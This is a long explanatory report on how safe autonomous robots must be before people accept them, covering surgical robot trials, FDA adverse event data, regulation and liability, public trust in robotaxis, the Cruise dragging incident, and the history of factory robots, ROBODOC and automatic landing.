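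Both networks learned from recordings of people operating the robot. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. In more than a quarter of the demonstrations, the operator deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover.

The robot then completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not trained on, with nobody steering or correcting it. It made mistakes and corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. A video released with *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one. The robot also coped when researchers changed its starting position or used dye to imitate blood, as Healthcare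 in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner's accuracy was 97% for the next step and 70% for the choice of correction. At one decision every three seconds, a 3% error rate means a wrong instruction about every 100 seconds. The next decision can override a wrong instruction while an instrument is still approaching the tissue, but it can't undo a cut to the wrong tube.

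The robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison. For that test, it moved its instruments without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same organs. During the operations, people loaded each new clip and swapped the tools, as a nurse normally would.

A more important limit is that the robot started after people had separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue and made both clearly visible. When surgeons injure the main bile duct, it is often because they mistake it for the duct they mean to cut, so this preparation removed much of the danger. Hansen and colleagues also left about 10% of organs out of the training data because their tubes crossed or branched abnormally. A hospital could leave such patients to surgeons, but only if a person or a machine recognized the abnormality in time.

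### What eight successes prove

A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of completing eight in a row, so the 95% upper limit on SRT-H's failure rate is about 31%, even for organs like those in the test.

Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 0.3% of gallbladder removals, although estimates vary. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's injury rate is no higher would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. If one injury occurred, it would take about 1,600 operations, and if two occurred, about 2,100. As with driverless cars, a robot would have to be much safer than people to have a good chance of completing the first 1,000 without an injury.

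Showing a modest improvement takes far more operations. A study would need about 40,000 operations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% lower injury rate, by the same reasoning that gave 11 billion miles for cars.

The robot would also have to correct nearly all of its own mistakes. Suppose it makes six mistakes per operation and each one it fails to correct injures the duct. To match a 0.3% injury rate, it could leave only one mistake in 2,000 uncorrected. It made about 48 corrections in the eight test operations, which is only enough to show that it misses fewer than about one mistake in 16.

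A thousand operations is a small number for a common procedure. American surgeons remove over 750,000 gallbladders a year, about 2,000 a day, so robots in routine use could gather the evidence quickly. Reaching routine use is harder, because the first patients would have to accept a machine whose injury rate might be many times a surgeon's. A supervising surgeon could make those early operations safer, but each time the surgeon stepped in, it would be harder to tell how the robot would have done alone, as with Tesla's supervised driving.

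Even with surgeon-controlled robots, one hospital rarely performs enough operations to establish how reliable they are. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* reports 59 gallbladder removals with no complications during surgery, so the true complication rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. Surgeons finished two of the 59 without the robot, one because the robot's arms collided and could not reach an inflamed gallbladder, and the other because the surgeon found a liver tumor. An autonomous robot would also have to detect when an operation no longer matched its training.

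### Tests on living tissue

Living tissue is harder to work on than an organ on a rack because it moves with every breath and bleeds. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* adds that something may block the camera's view during a real operation, which might also challenge SRT-H.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested a single-camera version of SRT-H on three of its steps, using nine more pig organs, and compared the results with those from a learned simulator. A reliable simulator could replace many early tests. But these organs were also outside the body, and nine are too few to tighten the 31% limit much.

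In September 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* described a learned policy for removing the appendix that ran once in each of four live rabbits. The policy controlled two arms and could fire an electrosurgical tool, which cuts or seals tissue with electric current. The researchers believe no learned policy had done this in a living animal before. A surgeon placed the instruments, signaled the current phase of the operation to the policy, and could take over at any moment.

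In the fourth rabbit, one arm started close to the limits of its joints, and a separate safety limit stopped it before any of the policy's commands reached the tissue. The task failed, but not dangerously, which shows how a simple safeguard can contain an unproven controller. Only three animals remain as evidence about the policy itself. Even if it had performed perfectly in all three, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 63%.

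Two humanoid robots also took part in gallbladder removals on two live pigs in 2026, but surgeons controlled them throughout. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that the animals' breathing and a slight drift of the robots' bases kept moving the points where the instruments entered the body. People placed the clips by ordinary keyhole surgery because no clip applier fitted the robots. The trial tested whether humanoid hardware can hold surgical instruments steadily enough and did not test whether software can perform surgery.

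None of these learned systems has operated on a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI.

### Reports from operating rooms

Surgeon-controlled robots have a much longer record, but it is hard to interpret. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 10,624 reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 1,557 cases. In 1,078 cases, instruments moved without a command, switched off or otherwise operated in unintended ways.

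Dividing the reports by the procedures gives a rate of about 0.6%, but the true rate of problems was almost certainly higher. Hospitals that studied their own robots found malfunctions in an average of 3% of procedures, about six times the rate of malfunctions in the FDA data. About 98% of the reports to the FDA came from manufacturers and distributors, which have a legal duty to report, although people often describe the database as voluntary. But manufacturers can report only the problems they hear about, and a surgical team that replaces a faulty instrument and carries on may not tell anyone.

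Reporting habits also change. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. During that time the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and news coverage and FDA concern drew attention to robotic surgery, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the robots got worse. Reports of injury and death, which are harder to overlook, stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onward.

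The reports are even weaker evidence of cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that half of the 86 death reports filed before 2013 listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause, while nearly a third gave no cause. Malfunctions featured in 62% of the injury reports, but the share among all robotic surgery injuries is probably lower, because people are less likely to report a surgeon's error to a device database. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had nine times the death rate of other robotic surgery, but they are also riskier operations, so the robot may not have contributed to the difference.

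The data are more useful for showing how teams cope when a robot fails. In 1,104 events, the team restarted the system, switched to another surgical method or postponed the operation. System errors and camera problems made up only 7% of reports but led to 59% of the switches to another method. Such failures are tolerable because a surgeon can finish the operation without the robot. An autonomous robot would still need a surgeon nearby, ready to take over partway through an operation they had not started.

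Newer studies have the same weaknesses. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports on robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, 56% of them hardware failures during surgery. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, attributed 31 significant complications to robotic staplers since 2014, but could not calculate a rate because nobody had counted how often surgeons used them. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still cites the study by Alemzadeh and colleagues as the most comprehensive source.

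Evidence about AI has the same problem. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined TruDi, a navigation system that guides surgeons during sinus surgery but does not operate by itself. In 2021, a Johnson & Johnson company announced that it had added AI to TruDi. In the roughly three years TruDi had been on the market before then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The Independent Variable (2026), which reproduces part of the investigation, puts the number of reports since then at 100 or more.

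An increase that large deserves investigation, but it does not show that the AI caused the harm. The reports are unconfirmed, and the second period was probably longer. Surgeons may also have used TruDi more often after the change, or become more willing to report problems. Investigators would need the number of operations with each version, and a record of what the software displayed before each injury, to measure the AI's effect.

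Recalls give somewhat better evidence because a manufacturer or regulator has identified a defect. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI medical devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them less than a year after the FDA authorized the device. Not all the devices were surgical, and a recall may involve only a software correction. Still, the number of early recalls suggests that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in use.

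### Clearance and software changes

Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 surgical robots reached the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually through laboratory tests rather than trials in patients. The other five had no suitable predecessor and went through De Novo, a review based on the device's risks. Once the FDA accepts a De Novo device, later devices can claim equivalence to it. Only 19 of the robots had clinical data in their applications, including all three at level 3.

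Clearance by similarity is reasonable for a new version of a familiar instrument, and it spares patients needless trials. But small differences accumulate. If each robot is slightly more autonomous than the last, the tenth may differ greatly from the first even though no step required a full trial. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep" and ask whether a device without machine learning should serve as the comparison for one that has it.

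Robots at levels 4 and 5 might instead need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. That would bring better evidence, but the time and cost could keep out smaller companies and discourage work on less common operations.

Learned software adds another complication because developers want to keep improving it. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

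Such a plan works well for a narrow change, like retraining a network to find the same landmark on scans from a new machine. It would be harder to write one for a policy such as SRT-H, because retraining it to clip better might also change how it cuts.

### Who answers for an error

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, the surgeon directly controls every movement. Lee and colleagues explain that this definition makes the surgeon entirely responsible for the procedure's safety. Courts can still hold a manufacturer liable for a defect or a hospital liable for poor training and maintenance.

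A surgeon can reasonably take responsibility for a bone-milling robot after checking its plan against a scan. SRT-H chooses its next action every few seconds, so there is no such plan to check. The surgeon would have to notice a wrong movement and stop it in time. An instrument moving at two centimeters a second travels a centimeter in the half second the surgeon might take to react, which is more than enough to damage a duct. Bainbridge's argument about people as backups also applies to a surgeon in this role.

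Constant supervision also removes much of the reason to buy the robot. If a step takes a surgeon ten minutes, a robot that is 41% slower takes about 14, and the surgeon has to watch the whole time. Autonomy would ease the shortage of surgeons that Hansen and colleagues describe only if one surgeon could safely oversee several robots or leave the room. Hospitals would then need the manufacturer to accept more responsibility, and the manufacturer would want strong evidence of safety first. Regulation is also unsettled. Lee and colleagues note that a robot making its own decisions might count as practicing medicine, which the FDA does not regulate.

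### Delivery robots

Delivery robots already work in hospitals without anyone watching each movement. Aethon's TUG is a wheeled cart that carries meals, linen and medicines along corridors and calls elevators by radio. Moxi, from Diligent Robotics, fetches supplies and laboratory samples for nurses and has an arm that can press elevator buttons. A cart that carries linen does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it generally needs no FDA clearance.

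Delivery robots can be useful at a success rate that would be unacceptable in surgery. Suppose that a successful delivery saves a nurse ten minutes, while a failed one takes 15 minutes of staff time because someone has to find and free the robot. The robot saves time overall if more than 60% of its deliveries succeed. At 95%, a hundred deliveries would save over 14 hours.

Most errors by hospital delivery robots are recoverable. A robot blocked by a bed in the corridor can stop and wait, and a nurse can fetch a late blanket by hand. The robot must still reliably avoid hitting frail patients, but at walking pace an ordinary scanner and brakes can provide most of that protection. Locked drawers and a bedside check reduce the risk of medicine reaching the wrong person. Staff can keep carrying urgent cargo such as blood until the robot has delivered linen reliably.

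A fault shared across a fleet can make even these robots dangerous. In 2022 the security company Cynerio reported five flaws in the system that controls TUG fleets, and Aethon released fixes. Before the fixes, an attacker could have taken control of the robots remotely, used them to block corridors or elevators, and interfered with deliveries of medicine across a hospital.

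## How safe must a machine be before people accept it?

In surveys, people usually want self-driving cars to be several times safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars already are, judging by injury crashes, yet most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. People who have ridden in one are far more comfortable, partly because they were already willing to try it. A company can also lose trust quickly. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, partly because it had not told regulators plainly what happened.

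### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how much a machine deserves that trust. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

People who trust a machine too little may reject one that could help them, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Too much trust can be dangerous. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day, until it ran aground.

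Trust should also vary by function. A nurse might reasonably trust a delivery robot to stop for a patient but not to bring the right medicine. And trust should change when the machine changes, which Lee and See call resolution. Public confidence in self-driving cars seems to have little resolution. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that an index of American vehicle owners' confidence was 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024, although Waymo's driverless mileage had grown several times over. News of recalls may have offset the good crash data, or most people may never have seen the data.

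### Overtrust in robots

People can follow a robot they have just watched fail. Robinette and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot led each participant to a meeting room, performing badly for half of them. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot toward an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the door they knew.

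Some participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, so people in a real fire might behave differently. But the experiment shows that a few minutes' experience of a robot's mistakes may not be enough to correct overtrust.

A product's name can encourage overtrust too. In a survey by the motoring group AAA, 22% of Americans expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. AAA also found growing fear of fully self-driving cars, so the public can overtrust one kind of automation while fearing another.

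### Which risks people accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk they find acceptable. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Robotaxis pose a voluntary risk to their passengers and an involuntary one to pedestrians.

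Starr's method assumes that society has already struck a good balance between risks and benefits. But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly, and found that they are less willing to accept risks that seem new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic. Driverless cars are new, their passengers can't control them, and a bad software release can affect thousands of cars at once.

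### How many times safer?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group judged whether various death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, were acceptable for human-driven traffic. A second group judged the same rates for self-driving traffic. The researchers then compared the death rates that equal shares of each group accepted, rather than asking people how much safer a self-driving car should be.

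Liu, Wang and Vincent's *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* added 549 people in South Korea and also analyzed less serious harm. The table shows how many times safer self-driving traffic had to be than human-driven traffic for people to accept both equally.

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Being five times as safe means 80% fewer deaths. The similar results in two countries make the finding more credible. However, interviewers recruited people in places such as parks and shopping malls, so neither sample is nationally representative.

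The ratios are more informative than the rates. Half of the South Korean respondents accepted human driving only if its death rate were about an eighth of the country's actual rate, yet South Koreans still travel by car. People evidently tolerate more risk in practice than they endorse in a survey, and they may do the same with self-driving cars.

To find out why people are stricter with machines, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students accepted less risk from the car because they trusted it less, not because they feared it more. Some students may not have believed that the car was equally safe. If so, better evidence of its safety might persuade them when reassurance would not.

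Human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. That ratio already exceeds what people in both countries said they would require for injuries. Whether Waymo's cars also have a lower death rate remains unproven. If people meant what they said and knew about the crash data, more of them should now be willing to ride.

### Why people demand so much

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, trace people's high safety demands for self-driving cars partly to overconfidence in their own driving. They asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. A person who believes this has little reason to switch to a car that prevents only 10% of accidents, and only 11% of respondents would ride in one. The more highly people rated their own driving, the more safety they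 demanded.

That question did not let anyone claim to be worse than average, so a second survey asked 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of other drivers.

The second explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person. Respondents in both surveys generally wanted a self-driving car to be safer than a human taxi driver before they would ride in one.

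In an experiment with 1,925 people recruited online, the researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own abilities. That group lowered their estimates of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overconfidence therefore may not cause people's high demands on self-driving cars, even though the two are correlated. All three studies asked about imaginary rides, which people may judge differently from real ones.

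People also react badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine that failed to work 2% of the time to one that failed only 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The researchers suggest that advertising self-driving cars mainly as lifesavers may backfire, because each death then looks like a broken promise.

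### What people say and what riders do

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% were very or extremely comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else.

That difference doesn't show how much a ride changes minds, because nervous people are less likely to take one. A survey by the research company Cox Automotive gives better evidence because it asked riders whether their views had changed. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 83% said that riding had improved their opinion. Among people who had never ridden, 64% wanted the cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. But 18% of Cox's respondents said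 they had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's figure, so its sample may overrepresent people who are open to the technology.

Living near robotaxis may also make people more accepting of them. InsideEVs reports a survey of over 3,000 US consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chose its cities, and their residents may have been more favorable from the start.

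Attitudes to self-driving cars vary widely between countries and can change within a few years. A YouGov survey of eight countries found that 43% of people in Singapore would be comfortable riding in one, compared with only 20% in Britain (Auto Express, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*). In Australia, where the law does not yet allow fully driverless cars, the share of people who distrust the technology rose from 22% in 2023 to 34% in 2026 (techAU, *Australian sentiment drops Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

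Trust in self-driving vehicles also depends on what they carry. JD Power found that 54% of vehicle owners would highly trust a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% would trust it to transport children. Owners were fairly comfortable with self-driving trucks carrying goods, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with one.

People have similar doubts about surgery. In a December 2022 Pew survey of about 11,000 Americans, 59% said they would not want AI-based robots used in their own surgery. Few if any of them could have had autonomous surgery on soft tissue, so nearly all were answering without experience of it, like people who have never ridden in a robotaxi.

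Some objections have little to do with safety. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a US poll in which 32% would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that about 85% of people in a University of California San Diego analysis expected driverless cars to lead to job losses. Workers who expect a robot to replace them may oppose it however reliable it is.

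Robotaxis can find riders even if most people are uncomfortable with them. The 7% of US adults who told Pew they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one amount to nearly 19 million people, and Waymo has fewer than 4,000 cars. Opposition from people outside the cars matters more because they can press officials to restrict the service. In a poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for minimum government safety requirements, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said such requirements would address their concerns (*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

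### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet underneath it and severely injuring her. Pulling out of traffic, normally a way to reach a safe state, did further harm here because the car had lost track of her.

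Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the mayor's office, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Cruise Didn't Admit To Pedestrian Crash*. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had disclosed. The firm found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video in those meetings. Cruise said its staff meant to let the video "speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

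Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA but included it in its 30-day report. It never corrected its statement to the press. According to the law firm, quoted in IoT World Today, Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting reports that blamed their car rather than the Nissan for the initial collision.

California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

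The law firm Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound," according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes none of GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise went further than the law firm's findings, admitting in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

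GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

| Consequence | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | Crash |
| Recall of 950 cars | Crash |
| State penalty of $112,500 | Lack of candor |
| NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million | Lack of candor |
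| Federal criminal fine of $500,000 | Lack of candor |
| Suspension of driverless permits | Both |
| End of the robotaxi business | Both, along with cost and competition |

Cruise's penalties for poor disclosure total about $2.1 million, much less than the reported settlement. Losing regulators' trust probably hurt the company more through the suspension, which stopped it from earning fares or collecting driverless miles in its main market. The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, so we can't know how much candor would have helped. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in 2026, the company said it contacted NHTSA the same day, and its service kept operating. But the child's injuries were minor, and the car did not make them worse after stopping.

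### The dispute over early deployment

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared policies that would allow driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. As Shariff and colleagues summarize it, the report estimated that the 10% policy would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for nearly perfect cars. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and their experience on the road would help developers improve them faster.

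An early release of driverless cars can matter more through its effect on when better cars arrive than through the lives it saves directly. Suppose human drivers kill 36,000 people a year and driverless cars do a fifth of all driving. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 720 deaths a year, while cars 90% safer would prevent 6,480. Releasing the first kind five years before the second would save 3,600 lives. If experience with the early cars brought the better ones forward by a year, it would save another 5,760. But a scandal that kept driverless cars off the road for seven months once the better ones were ready would cancel out the original gain of 3,600 lives.

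Critics doubt that the public would respond as the policy requires. Liu, Wang and Vincent argue that crashes involving cars that are only slightly safer could provoke an overreaction and deter people from using better ones. Shariff and colleagues share this worry. They also found that only 11% would ride in a car that is 10% safer, which suggests that such cars might not take over much driving.

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance, 20 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 90, including 40 pedestrians. The cars would be 10% safer overall but twice as dangerous to pedestrians, many of whom would get no benefit from them. A regulator could prevent this by also requiring that the risk not rise for any major group of road users.

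The threshold is also hard to apply because, by Kalra and Paddock's mileage estimates, nobody could measure a 10% reduction in deaths until the cars were in wide use. A company that claims its cars are 10% safer than human drivers could easily be wrong, and the cars might even be more dangerous. Koopman's *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore treats who decides, and on what data, as the main ethical issue.

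The case for accepting imperfect cars is much stronger when the measured improvement is large. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement by the association of US state highway safety offices, calls for "progress, not perfection," based on the insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes. That finding supports expanding Waymo's service while correcting its recurring errors, but it is little evidence about the safety of a new company's cars that have only simulation results and a few thousand test miles.

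### Liability and insurance

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had bent down to find a dropped phone, and the car killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible, but about $200 million of the award was punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, so the verdict made overtrust a financial liability for the company.

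Large awards are especially hard on small fleets. A $243 million award would come to about 90 cents a mile if spread over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. A company with 1,000 robots would have to recover $243,000 from each. Even Cruise's reported settlement with the woman its car dragged comes to roughly $2 a mile over the 5 million or so driverless miles it had driven by then. Insurance lets a company replace this risk with a regular premium, but an insurer with little data on a new machine has to charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse coverage.

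A good safety record should lower the insurance premium. The insurer Zurich offers Tesla owners in Australia a discount for using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), techAU reports. The discount is a sign of confidence because Zurich will lose money if accidents are more frequent than it expects. However, the claim behind it, that accidents are seven times less frequent with the software driving, comes from Tesla. And because a person is still watching the road, the discount does not show what an insurer would charge for the same car without a driver.

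Insurers and courts also need the machine's records to work out who was at fault. Alexandra Wyard of Allianz UK says in Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* that timely access to vehicle data will be necessary, but that nobody has settled how companies will share it safely. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. British law makes things easier for the injured person, since the insurer of a self-driving car must pay first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

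## How long have earlier robots taken to go from demonstration to routine use?

Earlier robots took about two to thirty years to go from a convincing demonstration to regular service. Machines that handled goods in places closed to other people reached regular service fastest. Trains, airliners and taxis, which carry the public, each took at least 24 years.

In the table, "service" means real work for an owner or a paying customer, even if a person still supervises it. "Wide use" means roughly a thousand machines in regular operation, which is a low bar. Many of the dates are approximate, and some are disputable.

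| Technology | First convincing demonstration | First unattended or paying service | Wide use | Years between | Restrictions on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots | 1959, Unimate prototype | 1961, General Motors | By 1973 | 2, then up to 12 | Parts arrive in fixed positions, and people stay out of reach |
| Driverless metros | 1952, Paris, with a driver aboard | 1981, Kobe | About 2010 | 29, then about 29 | Closed track, often with doors along the platform |
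| Automatic landing | 1945, Britain | 1969, Paris, in fog | About 1980 | 24, then about 11 | Runways with radio guidance, and pilots supervising |
| Mine haul trucks | About 1996, Caterpillar | 2008, Chile and Australia | 2022 | 12, then 14 | Private roads, where every other vehicle reports its position |
| Warehouse robots | About 2004, Kiva | 2006, Staples | By 2012 | 2, then up to 6 | Fenced floor with printed markers |
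| ROBODOC | 1990, on dogs | 1994, Germany | Never | 4 | Bone clamped to the robot, and a surgeon watching |
| Robotaxis | 1995, Carnegie Mellon | 2020, Phoenix | About 2025 | 25, then 5 | Mapped areas with little snow, and remote staff on call |

The first factory robot, Unimate, went into use quickly because its job involved repeating the same movements in a spot where few people wanted to stand. It lifted hot castings out of a machine at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. Even so, its maker, Unimation, did not turn a profit until 1975.

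Keeping people away from a robot protects them only while the robot works properly. In January 1979, a system that fetched parts from tall racks at a Ford casting plant in Michigan gave wrong stock counts. Robert Williams climbed into the racks to get the parts himself, and one of the system's one-ton carts struck and killed him. He is the first person known to have been killed by a robot.

Kiva's warehouse robots slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who picks out the goods. They navigate by floor markers in areas that people stay out of, so they need little understanding of their surroundings. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and has since deployed over a million robots, most with limited autonomy, according to Epoch AI.

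The metros took so long partly because of money. Paris ran an automatic train with passengers on a 770-meter shuttle line from 1952 to 1956, but could not afford to automate other lines until 1966. Kobe's line, the first to run without staff aboard, was new, so its builders could design the track and stations around driverless trains.

### ROBODOC's rise and fall

A robot can also enter routine use and then leave it. ROBODOC milled the cavity for a hip implant in a patient's thigh bone. After tests on dogs, it first operated on a person in 1992, in Sacramento, and German hospitals began using it in 1994.

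Honl and colleagues (2003) compared robotic and manual hip replacement in a German trial of 154 patients. Surgeons had to finish by hand in 13 of the 74 robotic operations. Of the hips that the robot completed, 18% later dislocated, compared with 4% of those done by hand. The robot made patients' legs more equal in length, but when surgeons reoperated on the dislocated hips, they found damage to the muscles that steady the joint.

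ROBODOC's developers concentrated on making it cut bone precisely, and it did so well. The harm seems to have come from what surgeons had to do to the surrounding muscle to give the robot access. Former patients sued, and German hospitals had largely dropped ROBODOC by the mid-2000s. The FDA did not clear it for American hospitals until 2008, 16 years after the first operation in the United States.

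### Automatic landing

British engineers developed automatic landing because fog kept aircraft from reaching their airfields. In January 1945, a Boeing 247 used for radar research made what was probably the first completely automatic approach and landing. The government then set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit to make automatic landing dependable.

Radio beams from the ground could line an aircraft up with the runway but were not accurate enough for touchdown. Charnley describes in *Blind Landing* how the Blind Landing Experimental Unit added a magnetic cable to guide the aircraft left or right and a radio altimeter to measure its height. The unit had made over 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958, according to *The development of Automatic Landing*, an account by a former member.

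The air force accepted this system, which had a single autopilot. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) explains that it was unsuitable for airlines because, if the autopilot failed just above a foggy runway, the pilots might not be able to take over in time.

Britain's Air Registration Board required the risk of a fatal accident in an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. *The necessity for all weather operations*, a report of a talk by a unit superintendent, describes this as a higher level of safety than aviation had yet achieved.

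Redundancy made the target realistic. Suppose losing the autopilot in the last 30 seconds is always fatal. To meet the target, a single autopilot would have to run for an average of 83,000 hours between failures. If a second autopilot can take over from the first, a crash requires both to fail in the same 30 seconds. If they fail independently, each needs to average only about 26 hours between failures. If 1% of failures disable both at once, that rises to about 830 hours, still a hundredth of the figure for a single autopilot.

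The Vickers VC10 airliner had two autopilots, each of which checked itself and disconnected if its components disagreed. Lumsden writes in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that using two brought the required time between failures down to a practical level, and that the designers isolated the two systems to limit shared faults. The rival Hawker Siddeley Trident used three channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third.

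Proving the target by counting landings would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident. The VC10's engineers instead measured how the aircraft and its controls responded, built simulations from the results, and checked the simulations' predictions with test flights. Testing several aircraft still mattered, because the third VC10 floated too far along the runway before touching down, and the engineers had to reprogram the computer that controlled the final leveling-off.

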